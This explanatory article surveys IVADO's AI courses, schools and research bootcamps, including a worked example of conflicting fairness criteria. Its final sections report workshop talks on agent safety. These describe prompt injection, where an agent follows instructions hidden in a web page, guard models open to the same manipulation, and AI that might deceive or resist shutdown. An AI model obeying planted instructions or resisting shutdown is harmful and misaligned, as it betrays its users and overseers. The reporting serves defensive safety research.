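# IVADO's training programs: schools, bootcamps and courses on responsible AI

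## IVADO and its deep learning schools

IVADO is a consortium for research and training in artificial intelligence (AI), based at Université de Montréal. Its name comes from *Institut de valorisation des données*, or institute for data valorization. Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal launched it in September 2016, according to IVADO's mid-term report, *Excellence, full steam ahead!* (2021). Université Laval and McGill University are now partners too.

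The Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal program for large university projects, granted IVADO $93 million in 2016 and $124.5 million in 2023 (all sums here and below are in Canadian dollars). IVADO (2023) expected the second grant to bring in a total of $500 million over seven years. The money supports R3AI, a program named after the three qualities IVADO wants in AI: robust (based on sound models), reasoning (explainable, causal and modular) and responsible (ethical and inclusive).

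People often confuse IVADO with Mila and CIFAR. Mila is a separate non-profit research institute and one of IVADO's academic members. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was for years scientific director of both Mila and IVADO. CIFAR is a research organization in Toronto that leads the federal Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. IVADO is not one of the three national AI institutes that CIFAR set up under that strategy, which are Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton (Mila, *Rapport annuel 2018–2019*, 2020).

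IVADO offers four kinds of training: schools of about a week, research bootcamps that open its "thematic semesters" (months-long research programs on one subject), short courses for workplaces, and massive open online courses (MOOCs). The MOOCs are free to follow, but a certificate usually costs money. Much of this training touches on responsible AI, which means designing, using and governing AI with attention to fairness, rights, safety and accountability.

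In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network trained to predict text.

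### The IVADO/Mila Deep Learning School

Bengio launched the IVADO/Mila Deep Learning School in 2016 because, according to Mila, computing professionals were asking to add deep learning to their skills. The school has continued to target professionals: engineers, computer scientists, statisticians and technical project managers, especially from small and medium-sized firms. Professors and graduate students could also attend, mainly if they were new to deep learning. Applicants needed a little programming, ideally in Python, and basic linear algebra and statistics.

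The aim was to teach practical skills rather than to train researchers. After a week, participants should know the vocabulary, understand how to carry out a deep learning project, be able to pick the right type of network for a problem, and have some practice with the standard software.

The third edition, in French, ran from 22 to 26 October 2018 and drew 350 people, by Mila's count. According to Mila's *Annual Report 2019–2020* (2020), nearly 200 professionals came to the fourth edition in September 2019 and some 60 to the fifth that December, both in English. Part of the drop probably reflects timing and location, since the fourth and fifth editions were less than three months apart and the fifth took place in Vancouver, far from IVADO's home audience.

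Polytechnique Montréal's calendar notice, *IVADO/MILA deep learning school*, lists a price of $500 to $1,500 for the fourth edition but does not break the range down by type of participant. IVADO credited the federal Canada First Research Excellence Fund with making the fifth edition possible.

The sixth edition, also in English, is the latest known. Mila scheduled it online from 30 March to 29 April 2021, with an introductory session on 25 March. It offered 45 hours of teaching, considerably more than the week-long version, spread over five weeks so that people could fit the course around a job.

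### A week in Vancouver, December 2019

The full timetable of the fifth edition shows what the school taught (IVADO, 2019). IVADO and Mila ran this edition with the Data Science Institute of the University of British Columbia (UBC). Each day from Monday to Thursday had three lectures, followed by a 75-minute tutorial in which participants wrote code.

**Monday** covered machine learning in general. Gaétan Marceau Caron, an applied research scientist at Mila, began with the experimental protocol, the procedure for testing a model fairly. Its central rule is to judge a model on data not used in training, since a model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing them. After an introduction to machine learning, his colleague Jeremy Pinto presented the software tools. The tutorial covered data and performance measures in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

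**Tuesday** had the hardest mathematics of the week. A neural network turns an input into a prediction by multiplying numbers by adjustable weights, layer after layer, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. A "loss" L measures how wrong the prediction is. Improving the network requires the derivative ∂L/∂w for each weight w, which describes how L would change if w changed slightly. A modern network can have billions of weights, so calculating each derivative separately would take far too long.

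Backpropagation solves this with the chain rule of calculus. The software records every operation in a "computational graph", then works backward from the loss, reusing the derivatives it has already computed for later layers to get those for earlier ones. One backward pass gives them all. Optimization is the next step, and in its simplest form the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If η is too large, training overshoots and may never settle. If it is too small, training crawls. Marceau Caron gave all three of Tuesday's lectures, and in the tutorial participants applied a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, to data sorted into categories.

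On **Wednesday**, Pinto taught convolutional neural networks, the standard design for images at the time. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and does the same calculation at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. This also requires far fewer weights. A three-by-three filter on a black-and-white image has nine weights whatever the image's size, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 image needs more than 50,000.

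**Thursday** covered sequences such as sentences. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, updating a running summary after each. In a sequence-to-sequence model, one network might read a French sentence and another write the English translation. Mirko Bronzi of Mila taught these models and then natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. No session title that week mentioned the transformer, the newer design behind today's large language models, though by the 2021 edition Pinto was promising to cover it.

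**Friday** had no coding. Michiel van de Panne, a computer scientist at UBC, lectured on reinforcement learning all morning. The afternoon was about ethics. Golnoosh Farnadi, then an IVADO postdoctoral fellow at Polytechnique Montréal, spoke for an hour and three quarters on bias and discrimination in machine learning, then joined an hour-long panel with Evgueni Loukipoudis, chief technology officer of Canada's Digital Technology Supercluster, and two computer scientists, Fred Popowich of Simon Fraser University and Raymond Ng of UBC.

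Ethics thus took up 2 hours 45 minutes of about 25 hours of teaching, or 11%. This was as much time as reinforcement learning got, and more than a token amount for a technical course. But it came at the end of the week, and the only ethics lecture was on bias. Every panellist worked in computing or data science, so any discussion of law or philosophy came from people outside those fields. Participants spent five hours in tutorials practising with networks and data, but judging by their titles, none of these sessions had them check a model for unfair results.

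### The free online version

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, IVADO, Mila and Université de Montréal released a MOOC called *Deep Learning Essentials*, an alternative for people who could not take a week off or pay the schools' fee. IVADO's *Introducing two new online courses* (2020) announced it together with a second MOOC, on bias and discrimination in AI. Both had taken more than six months to make, so the pandemic affected the timing of the launch more than the decision to go online. Students work at their own pace on edX and pay only if they want a certificate.

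The course adapts the lectures of the Montréal school of September 2019. Bengio was its scientific director, and the teachers were Marceau Caron, Pinto, Bronzi and Farnadi, the same four who taught most of the Vancouver week. Class Central's *Deep Learning Essentials*, a course directory entry, sets out five modules:

1. Machine learning and experimental protocol
2. Introduction to deep learning, including backpropagation and optimization
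3. Convolutional neural networks
4. Recurrent neural networks, including sequence-to-sequence models and language processing
5. Bias and discrimination in machine learning

The first four modules follow the Vancouver school's Monday to Thursday schedule almost exactly. Reinforcement learning has no module, so bias is one of five modules, though not necessarily a fifth of the hours.

The closing module covers different notions of fairness and three points at which a developer can intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to examples from an under-represented group. In-processing changes the training itself, typically by adding a penalty for unfair predictions to the loss. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by changing the score at which a bank approves a loan. These are concrete methods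 that use what students have just learned, since someone who has finished module two can see what adding a term to the loss will do.

The course's main drawback is its age. According to Class Central, the course team last updated the tutorials in spring 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Backpropagation has not changed since, and the fairness methods still apply to systems that sort or score people. Marceau Caron promised that the course would cover transformers, but a student who wants to understand chatbots, or AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, will need another course afterwards.

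### CIFAR's summer school, and IVADO's small part in it

People most often confuse IVADO's school with the Deep Learning + Reinforcement Learning (DLRL) Summer School. The names are similar, both schools have been held in Montréal, and Bengio was involved in each. However, the DLRL school is CIFAR's and is for graduate students and researchers, whereas IVADO and Mila sought participants from industry.

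Hemmadi (2024), in *'Future leaders'*, a feature for the business news site The Logic, traces the deep learning school to July 2005, when 28 people met at the University of Toronto. Neural networks were out of fashion, and CIFAR was paying for a small program to keep researchers in the field in touch. Ten years later, a larger school in Montréal had room for about 150 people and was open to applicants from industry as well as universities. Students paid $500 and people from industry paid $1,000.

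In 2017 the Montréal organizers added a second school, on reinforcement learning. Mila named Graham Taylor, Aaron Courville and Bengio as organizers of the deep learning school and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup as organizers of the new one. CIFAR and the Centre de recherches mathématiques, a mathematics institute in Montréal, supported both. The combined event moved to Toronto the next year. Vector Institute's *2018 Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning Summer School* (2018) called this its first time in the city, which fits Hemmadi's account only if one counts from the Montréal school rather than the 2005 gathering.

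Since then the three national institutes have taken turns hosting the school. Amii co-organized it in Edmonton in 2019, and Mila hosted in 2020, when Amii (2020) described the rotation. *World's premier AI training program welcomes 300 students from around the world* (Guvendiren, 2021) names CIFAR as host of the virtual 2021 school and the three institutes as partners. Mila hosted again in 2023 and Vector in 2024. The 2025 school was back in Edmonton and lasted 12 days, according to Amii's *DLRL Summer School* (2025).

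IVADO is on none of these lists of hosts, and its traceable part is small:

- In 2017 it put the school in its events calendar. The entry, IVADO's *Deep Learning Summer School and Reinforcement Learning Summer School* (2017), repeats the organizers' description and gives IVADO no role.
- In 2021 Bengio spoke, and CIFAR gave IVADO as one of Bengio's three affiliations.
- In 2023 Mila thanked IVADO as a non-profit partner, alongside the National Research Council Canada and below the corporate sponsors.

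IVADO can fairly be described as an occasional supporter of CIFAR's summer school, which it does not seem to have regarded as its own. *Upcoming dates*, IVADO's training calendar for 2019 to 2021, lists the Vancouver deep learning school and the MOOCs but not CIFAR's school.

The DLRL school grew quickly once deep learning became fashionable, then shrank when it returned to meeting in person after the pandemic.

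| Year | Place | Participants | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Toronto | 28 | Hemmadi |
| 2018 | Toronto | Over 250, from 20 countries | Vector Institute |
| 2019 | Edmonton | Over 300, from 36 countries | Mila |
| 2020 | Online | Over 300, from 45 countries | Amii |
| 2021 | Online | 300 | Guvendiren |
| 2023 | Montréal | Over 150, from 19 countries | Mila |
| 2024 | Toronto | About 190 | Hemmadi |

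Mila reported about sixty countries for 2018 instead of 20, probably by mistake, because Vector gives "over 60" as the number of countries the 1,200 applicants came from. The school admitted about one applicant in five. Hemmadi reports that some 3,000 people have attended it in 20 years, including Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI.

In 2023, CIFAR and Mila put special emphasis on building ethical practice into each stage of AI development. Elissa Strome, who directs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, said this was because students often finish their degrees without looking closely at the social effects of AI. Farnadi, by then a core member of Mila, introduced AI ethics and technical ways to reduce discrimination. Other speakers discussed fairness and inequality, and Gina Doxtator and Amy Licker led a module on Indigenous perspectives. Bengio went beyond bias to discuss safety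 and the concentration of power. This is hard to compare with the 11% in Vancouver because Mila's account of the week lists topics but not hours.

The 2024 program included a panel on AI safety on the second day and a talk on the ninth about keeping AI's goals in line with those of its makers. But Sarath Chandar of Polytechnique Montréal opened the school by calling large language models "still very dumb models", and thought a truly intelligent system might take a century. He was standing in for Geoffrey Hinton, who by then thought human-level AI might be as little as five years away. Two years later, Chandar's estimate already looks much worse than Hinton's.

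### The successor: CIFAR's AI Frontiers School

In 2026 CIFAR replaced the DLRL format with the AI Frontiers School, which will cover a different subject at each edition. AI safety, which had a panel and a talk in 2024, was the subject of the entire first edition, held in downtown Toronto from 22 to 24 June. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke there (CIFAR, 2026).

The new school lasts two and a half days, compared with 12 in 2025. It also admits a narrower group, limited to doctoral students in their early years and advanced master's students who plan to do a PhD. The fee was $250, and CIFAR paid for travel within Canada and provided lodging, so attending probably cost a student from Halifax or Vancouver less than the cheapest place at IVADO and Mila's 2019 school in Montréal.

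The Toronto program combined lectures on the foundations of AI safety and on reducing risk with practical sessions, ending in a half-day red-teaming exercise. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails, for example by trying to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, so that developers can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. Participants in Vancouver had instead spent their practical sessions getting networks to work.

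The announced speakers came from technical and social fields. They included Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of Université de Montréal, the two directors of CIFAR's research program under the Canadian AI Safety Institute. That program paid for the school. Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute were again the partners, and IVADO had no listed role.

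## Teaching bias, fairness and AI ethics

IVADO's week-long deep learning school included one afternoon on ethics. In June 2019, IVADO held a four-day summer school on the subject in Montréal, which it later turned into a free online course. It also offers an introduction to AI ethics in French, and in 2026 it joined a school on AI and human rights that Mila had run since 2023.

### The 2019 summer school

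The International Summer School on Bias and Discrimination in AI ran from 3 to 6 June 2019 in Mila's auditorium. It carried the names of both IVADO and Mila, but all four organizers came from IVADO: Jihane Lamouri, diversity coordinator; Golnoosh Farnadi, who gave the ethics lecture in Vancouver six months later; Martin Gibert, ethics researcher; and Brian Moore, training coordinator. According to IVADO's *International Summer School on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2019), government and industry employees paid $1,500, people from non-profits $400 and students $200. Applicants did not have to be programmers, but IVADO strongly recommended a basic understanding of machine learning.

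The full program in IVADO (2019) comes to about 21 hours of teaching. Judging by the titles, a little under half of that time went to machine learning methods and the rest to law, public policy, workplaces and design.

Monday began with a keynote by Rachel Thomas, co-founder of fast.ai, which makes a popular deep learning course for programmers. Tania Saba, a professor of industrial relations at Université de Montréal, then gave an introduction to bias and discrimination. Deborah Raji, an engineering student who had already published research on bias in computer vision, spoke about the lack of diversity in the technology industry. Pedro Saleiro of the University of Chicago led the whole afternoon and spent half of it on a tutorial on Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing models.

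An auditor gives Aequitas a table with one row per person, showing the model's decision, the actual outcome and the person's group. The software calculates error rates for each group, compares them with those of a reference group and flags gaps larger than the auditor allows. It needs no access to the model's inner workings, so a city could audit a system it had bought.

On Tuesday morning, Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research explained where bias comes from, Farnadi presented definitions of fairness, and François Laviolette of Université Laval lectured on bias in machine learning. After lunch, Petra Molnar, a lawyer studying automated decisions in Canada's immigration system, spoke on human rights. Noël Corriveau, an adviser to the federal government's chief information officer, then presented Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and led a 90-minute workshop. The assessment is a questionnaire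 that federal departments complete before they automate a decision. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision.

Wednesday was the technical day. Kiciman and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, spent the morning on the practical difficulties of building fair models. Behrouz Babaki, an IVADO postdoctoral researcher, covered learning under fairness constraints, where training must reduce the model's errors while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit. Will Hamilton of McGill applied constraints to graph embeddings, which turn each member of a network, such as a social platform user, into a list of numbers. The constraints are meant to stop anyone from working out a trait like gender from those numbers. Yasmeen Hitti and Andrea Jang, research interns at Mila,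 presented BiaslyAI, their project on gender bias in text. Audrey Durand of McGill spoke about bias in health applications.

Thursday opened with a session on law, a subject on which IVADO now has a separate short course. The next speakers were Terrence Wilkerson, an entrepreneur whom the authorities in the Bronx had twice wrongfully accused of serious crimes, and Elizabeth Bender, a New York legal aid lawyer who had challenged the state's bail system in court. They had 40 minutes, the same time Farnadi had to cover definitions of fairness. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin of Polytechnique Montréal then presented the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI that Université de Montréal had launched after public consultations. The afternoon covered harmful product design, inclusive teams and recommendations for the future.

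Few technical courses of the time put a defendant, a human rights lawyer and the head of Google's ethics team in front of the same audience, but this breadth left less room for depth. Forty minutes is very little time to teach definitions of fairness, since audits, constraints and much of the policy debate depend on which definition one uses.

### The online course

IVADO had planned to film the school and release it as a MOOC in late 2019. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* opened on edX on 25 March 2020, with Farnadi as scientific director. Class Central's *Bias and Discrimination in AI* names Thomas, Kiciman and Farnadi as the instructors and gives four modules:

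1. The concepts of bias and fairness: types of bias, then fairness criteria and metrics
2. Fields where people have found problems: privacy, labour, the legal system, public policy and health
3. Institutional remedies: the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the Montreal Declaration
4. Technical remedies: fairness constraints in graph embeddings, and gender bias in text

The course has seven and a half hours of video, with a quiz after each segment. That is a little over a third of the school's teaching time. The outline doesn't include the Aequitas tutorial or the talks on design and inclusive teams. The part on the legal system may include Wilkerson and Bender's session.

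The course is for professionals and academics who know basic mathematics and programming, and IVADO again recommends some knowledge of machine learning. Someone without that background could probably still follow modules 2 and 3. The Findcourses directory entry, *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, estimates four to six hours of work a week. Truescho's directory entry of the same title gives a length of four weeks, so the course takes about 20 hours in total.

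The optional certificate cost $149 in July 2024, probably in US dollars, since edX usually sets its prices in that currency. Truescho put enrolment at 3,877 in March 2026, or roughly 650 people a year since the launch. However, enrolling is free, and the number who finished is not known.

The course is probably still open. edX's *Free online courses from Université de Montréal* included it in August 2026, although the listing does not prove that new students can enrol.

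### Why fairness criteria conflict

Deleting sensitive information, such as race or gender, from the training data, a common first idea, does not guarantee that a model is fair. When the MOOC came out, Laviolette called trusting in this "head-in-the-sand thinking", as IVADO reported. One reason is that other data can stand in for what the developer removed. A postal code may reveal a good deal about a person's race or income, and a model can learn to use it. Developers therefore need to measure how a model treats each group, which requires a criterion.

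Three fairness criteria are standard in the field. They apply, for example, to a model that approves or refuses loan applicants, some of whom are qualified, meaning they would repay.

- **Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in every group.
- **Equalized odds** requires the same error rates. Qualified people must have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so must unqualified people.
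- **Predictive parity** requires that approval mean the same thing in every group, so that the same share of approved people turn out to be qualified.

A model usually can't meet all three, though each sounds reasonable. The following example, which does not come from the course, shows why. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, with 60 qualified in group A and 30 in group B. The model approves 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in both groups.

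| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All applicants approved | 52 of 100 (52%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |
| Approved applicants who are qualified | 48 of 52 (92%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly and fails the other two criteria. The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that is qualified. Call the base rate p, the approval rate among the qualified t, and the approval rate among the unqualified f. Then

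overall approval rate = tp + f(1 − p)

share of approved people who are qualified = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Equalized odds makes t and f the same for both groups, but p still differs, so the approval rates and the shares of qualified people among those approved generally differ too. The approval rates would match only if t equalled f, but such a model is useless because it approves qualified and unqualified people equally often. The shares would match if f were zero, that is, if the model never approved an unqualified person. Even a perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and so fail demographic parity.

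Correcting a model on one fairness criterion worsens it on another. To raise group B's approval rate to 52%, the lender must approve 21 more people, but only six of those refused were qualified, so at least 15 of the 21 will be unqualified. Lowering group A's rate to 31% instead means refusing at least 17 more qualified people. If the lender prefers predictive parity, it can cut the number of unqualified people approved in group B from seven to two, which raises the qualified share of that group's approvals to 92%. But then an unqualified person in group A is about three and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

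This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over the scores that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A course at the University of Edinburgh assigns an article from that year, by Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson of ProPublica, with a headline describing bias in such scores as "mathematically inevitable". The headline slightly overstates the problem. When groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, a score must fail at least one reasonable fairness criterion, but it can fail by a little or a lot, and some failures do much more harm than others.

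A course can teach students to calculate each fairness measure, recognize when two of them conflict and work out who would be worse off under a proposed fix. But it cannot settle which measure to adopt, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is and who should bear it. For example, refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is a different harm from keeping an innocent person in jail before trial.

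The choice also depends on whether the data are reliable. Equalized odds and predictive parity both assume that the label "qualified" is correct. If a court's model uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, an arrest on a false accusation counts against the person, and a group that the police arrest more often will seem to have a higher base rate than it really has. Demographic parity does not use the label, so the case for it is stronger when the label is suspect. When the label is reliable, equalized odds is usually easier to defend, since it does not require a lender to refuse people who would repay or to approve people who would not. Wilkerson's session was therefore relevant to the mathematics.

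### The introduction to AI ethics in French

*Introduction à l'éthique de l'IA* is a free edX course for people who read French and want to study more than bias. Gibert, who helped organize the 2019 school, signs the course's certificates (Université de Montréal, 2025) and is its only author known by name. He works for both IVADO and Université de Montréal's Centre for Research on Ethics. IVADO describes the course as a varied overview of the ethical issues AI raises but does not list its modules. edX still listed the course in August 2026.

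IVADO's *Ethics and digital intelligence*, an interview separate from the course, outlines Gibert's general approach. It distinguishes the ethics of AI as a whole from the ethics of algorithms, which is one part of it. The ethics of AI covers whether to use self-driving cars at all, while the ethics of algorithms covers how to program one for an unavoidable accident. When principles conflict in such a case, Gibert sees two options: rank the principles or choose at random.

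Gibert also doubts that anyone can certify a system as "ethical" in the way a lawyer can call it legal. A self-driving car may prevent accidents but still harm the environment by encouraging people to travel alone. In another of Gibert's examples, the makers of an app that estimates whether its user has caught a virus have to decide how many healthy people it may wrongly warn and how many infected people it may miss, which is the same kind of choice as the one between t and f above.

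The interview classes biased algorithms and a lack of diversity as short-term problems, job losses and surveillance as medium-term, and a hostile superintelligence as long-term. This was a common way to divide the field, but it no longer works well because several of these problems now need attention at once, and a student could take "long-term" to mean that a problem can wait.

### The Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights

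Mila runs this school, and IVADO joined it late. Catherine Régis, a law professor at Université de Montréal, launched it in 2023 with Mila and the university. According to Mila, the first edition had 39 participants (Mila, 2023) and the second had 40 (Mila, 2024), from 20 countries each time. The fourth edition, in Mexico City from 17 to 22 May 2026, was the first held outside Montréal. The Mexican public research centre CINVESTAV hosted it, and IVADO was a partner.

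Mila's *Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights* offers 40 places to graduate students, early-career researchers and professionals, according to its program page. Applicants need basic expertise in AI or experience in a relevant field such as law or policy. Each day has a theme, with theory in the morning and workshops or case studies in the afternoon. Students learn to apply existing frameworks, including the Montreal Declaration and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The work takes about 40 hours, nearly twice the teaching time of the 2019 bias school. Students at Quebec universities can earn three credits by passing an evaluation that takes about six more hours.

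The summer school covers much more than bias. Mila's *Highlights from the 2025 Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights* (2025) records that participants studied migration, children's rights, freedom of expression and how different regions govern AI. Bengio spoke, as did Molnar, who had spoken at IVADO's school six years earlier. In the blog post *Rethinking Responsibility* (2025), a participant who works in software and cognitive science describes arriving with the expectation of learning fairness metrics and technical ways to reduce bias, and leaving with a wider view of the human problems that other fields see in AI. The 2026 edition added mental health, disability and conversational agents.

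Fees have risen considerably since 2024, when Mila and the university ran the school without IVADO.

| Participant | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate student at a Quebec university (in 2026, also at CINVESTAV) | $150 | $250 |
| Other graduate student | $300 | $450 |
| Postdoctoral researcher, public sector or non-profit | $955 | $1,150 |
| Private sector | $1,255 | $1,750 |

The fee does not cover travel and lodging, which matters more for a Montréal student when the school is in Mexico. Mila offers a limited number of scholarships that can cover these costs as well as the fee. The people who select participants do not see who has asked for one.

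IVADO's own contribution is unclear. IVADO (2025) announced that it was helping to provide theory and practical tools, without saying whether it provided funding or teachers. The clearest link is Régis, who directs the school and, according to Mila (2025), is also IVADO's director of social innovation and international policies. IVADO can call itself a partner in one edition, but Mila and Université de Montréal designed the school and ran it for its first three years.

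Mila's *Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights* (2026), the organizers' account of the week-long Mexican edition, reports that 39 people of 20 nationalities attended and 28 speakers taught. All those surveyed said they had learned something new, and 96% would recommend the school. With at most 39 answers and normal rounding, 96% is possible only if one person in 23 to 28 said "no", so at least 11 participants probably did not answer that question. One participant reported that ten members of the group had started a joint international project, which is better evidence than a satisfaction score, though it is too early to know its results.

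Mila says that 93% of participants in earlier editions of the school went on to put responsible AI practices in place in their organization or community. The figure relies on participants' own reports, and people who choose a school like this might well have done the same without it.

### Bias courses and AI agents

IVADO designed its bias school and MOOC for models that sort and score people. These models are still widely used, and the material still suits them well. AI models now also act as agents, with tools such as a web browser or an email account. IVADO covers agents in a separate research bootcamp, so someone who takes only the bias course will miss two kinds of problem.

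First, unfairness becomes harder to measure. Each criterion in the loan example needs a clear decision about each person and, except for demographic parity, an outcome to check it against. If a company asks an agent to find job candidates, the agent chooses which sites to search, whom to write to first and whose reply to follow up, and there is no recorded approval or refusal for anyone it never finds. An auditor could still compare the final shortlist by group, as Aequitas would, but would also need a record of the agent's steps and some estimate of who could have been on the list.

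The other kind has little to do with comparing groups. An agent can treat every group alike and still delete files, spend money or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The safeguards are limits on what the agent may access, human approval before irreversible steps, and a reliable way to stop it. The MOOC's outline doesn't list any of these as a topic. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment in module 3 comes closest because it has officials think about consequences before they use a system, but it works best when they can say in advance what the system will decide.

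## Research bootcamps on AI agents, statistics and governance

IVADO teaches the safety of AI agents mainly through its thematic semesters, which are primarily research programs. Specialists come to Montréal to work on one subject, and students and other researchers pay a small fee to attend the bootcamp and workshops.

### How a thematic semester works

Researchers propose the subjects of IVADO's semesters. Under the *Call for Proposals* for 2028, a semester lasts four to six months and typically has an opening bootcamp, three week-long workshops and 10 to 14 long-term visitors, who each stay at least a month. The bootcamp gives everyone a common foundation. Each workshop takes up to 70 people and has four or five one-hour talks a day, which leaves time for discussion. IVADO pays the speakers' travel and gives long-term visitors $4,200 a month towards housing and travel. Other participants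 pay their own expenses.

IVADO will support up to four semesters in 2028, and proposals were due on 9 February 2026. Its scientific committee was to assess them in March and advise an international committee, which was to review them in May. The criteria include fit with R3AI, timeliness, the size of the research community and whether leading researchers have said they want to come. The earliest semester will start about 20 months after the May review. That is a long time in AI, so organizers who want current material will have to leave much of the program open until closer to the start.

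The format is flexible. In early 2025 IVADO held a semester on large language models in Berkeley, California, with the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, and in early 2026 one on reasoning in artificial and biological systems. None of the three semesters described below followed the standard plan. Two had a bootcamp but only two workshops, and the third had three workshops and no bootcamp.

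An IVADO semester differs from a course in that speakers present current research, some of it unsettled, and nobody checks what the audience has learned. For the 2026 events, IVADO offered a certificate of participation on request but advertised no exam or university credit. Students and academics pay less than other participants for a single bootcamp or workshop in *Autonomous LLM Agents*, *Statistical Foundations of AI* and *The Governance of AI*.

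| Participant | Agents, 2025 | Statistics, 2026 | Governance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $40 | $70 | $70 |
| Postdoctoral or early-career researcher | $70 | $110 | $110 |
| Professor or senior researcher | $120 | $150 | $150 |
| Industry or other, IVADO member | $240 (bootcamp only) | $280 | $250 |
| Industry or other, non-member | Not listed | $980 | $500 |

The 2025 prices include tax and the 2026 prices do not, so a student's fee roughly doubled, to about $80. That is still well below the $200 students paid for the 2019 bias school.

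### The agents bootcamp, August 2025

When IVADO (2025) announced the semester *Autonomous LLM Agents: Risks and Scientific Challenges*, it asked how to build large language model (LLM) agents that can work without constant supervision and how to guarantee that they are reliable and safe. The organizers were Siva Reddy of McGill; Dawn Song and Alane Suhr of the University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio; Christopher Pal of Polytechnique Montréal; Yu Su of Ohio State University; and Victor Zhong of the University of Waterloo.

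Reddy, Suhr and Zhong ran the bootcamp at Université de Montréal from 12 to 15 August. IVADO scheduled 19.5 hours of teaching and discussion. Each day began with a 90-minute survey of one area, continued with research talks and ended with a tutorial.

| Day | Subject | Survey | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Coding agents | Daniel Fried, Carnegie Mellon University | Training agents to debug programs |
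| Wednesday | Browsing agents | Siva Reddy | Building and evaluating web agents |
| Thursday | Robotics | Liam Paull, Université de Montréal | Building general-purpose control for robots |
| Friday | Multi-agent and human-in-the-loop interaction | Alane Suhr | How cooperation emerges among agents |

Coding and browsing agents work in a similar loop. The language model takes in the task and the current state of the program or web page, then selects an action, such as running a test or clicking a button. It uses the result to select the next action, and repeats this until it marks the task complete. Robots are more difficult because their actions are physical, and the fourth day covered settings where other agents and people also make choices.

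IVADO promised that the bootcamp would cover the risks of agents as well as their capabilities. However, judging by the titles, none of the 15 surveys, talks and tutorials was mainly about safety or security. Speakers may well have discussed risks in these sessions, but participants had no exercise like the red-teaming at CIFAR's AI Frontiers School. By contrast, safety was a main subject of six of the 21 talks at the first workshop.

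The $240 industry rate covered only the bootcamp, the part of the semester that dealt least with making agents safe. The rate was for people from companies, who were probably the most likely to put agents to work soon.

### What the two workshops taught about safety

The first workshop, from 3 to 6 October 2025, covered the capabilities and safety of agents. The second, from 17 to 19 November, was on putting them to use, and it filled up. Registered participants could get early recordings. Everyone else can read two attendees' accounts on IVADO's website, Tur's *Remarks from IVADO’s First Workshop* (2025) and Zambrano's *When AI Becomes Agentic* (2026). Both writers have ties to the organizers (Tur is a student in the McGill research group that Reddy co-leads), and their accounts mostly report the speakers' claims, with little of the evidence.

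Song argued in October that cybersecurity is the front line of AI safety. An attacker can reach a simple chatbot only through the conversation, but an agent also retrieves documents, keeps a memory and uses tools. According to Tur, Song's team showed that each of these creates new weaknesses. For example, a model may follow instructions hidden in a web page because it receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text. Song called for standard, reproducible ways to assess such risks.

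Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign proposed putting the defences outside the main model. In this design, a primary agent coordinates smaller ones, each with safety rules for its own field. A company can then change a rule without retraining anything, and can protect a model whose weights it can't access. However, if a guard is built on a language model, the same hidden text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the guard.

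Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon discussed what a guardrail should do after it detects a problem. A chatbot can refuse, but an agent that stops after moving half a customer database to a new server may leave both copies unusable. Bajcsy's approach comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as aircraft. A filter predicts whether the agent's actions will lead to failure and, if so, steers it back to safety in time. This requires a clear definition of failure, which is easier to write for a robot that might drop a cup than for an agent that might send a misleading email.

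Bengio wanted to avoid AI agents where possible. His proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and would only make predictions. It would estimate how probable different explanations of the data are, then use them to answer questions such as how likely an action is to cause serious harm. A system without goals should have no motive to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. But companies want AI that does things, so a Scientist AI would probably check agents' plans instead of replacing agents. Its predictions would then have to be right even about plans unlike any it had seen.

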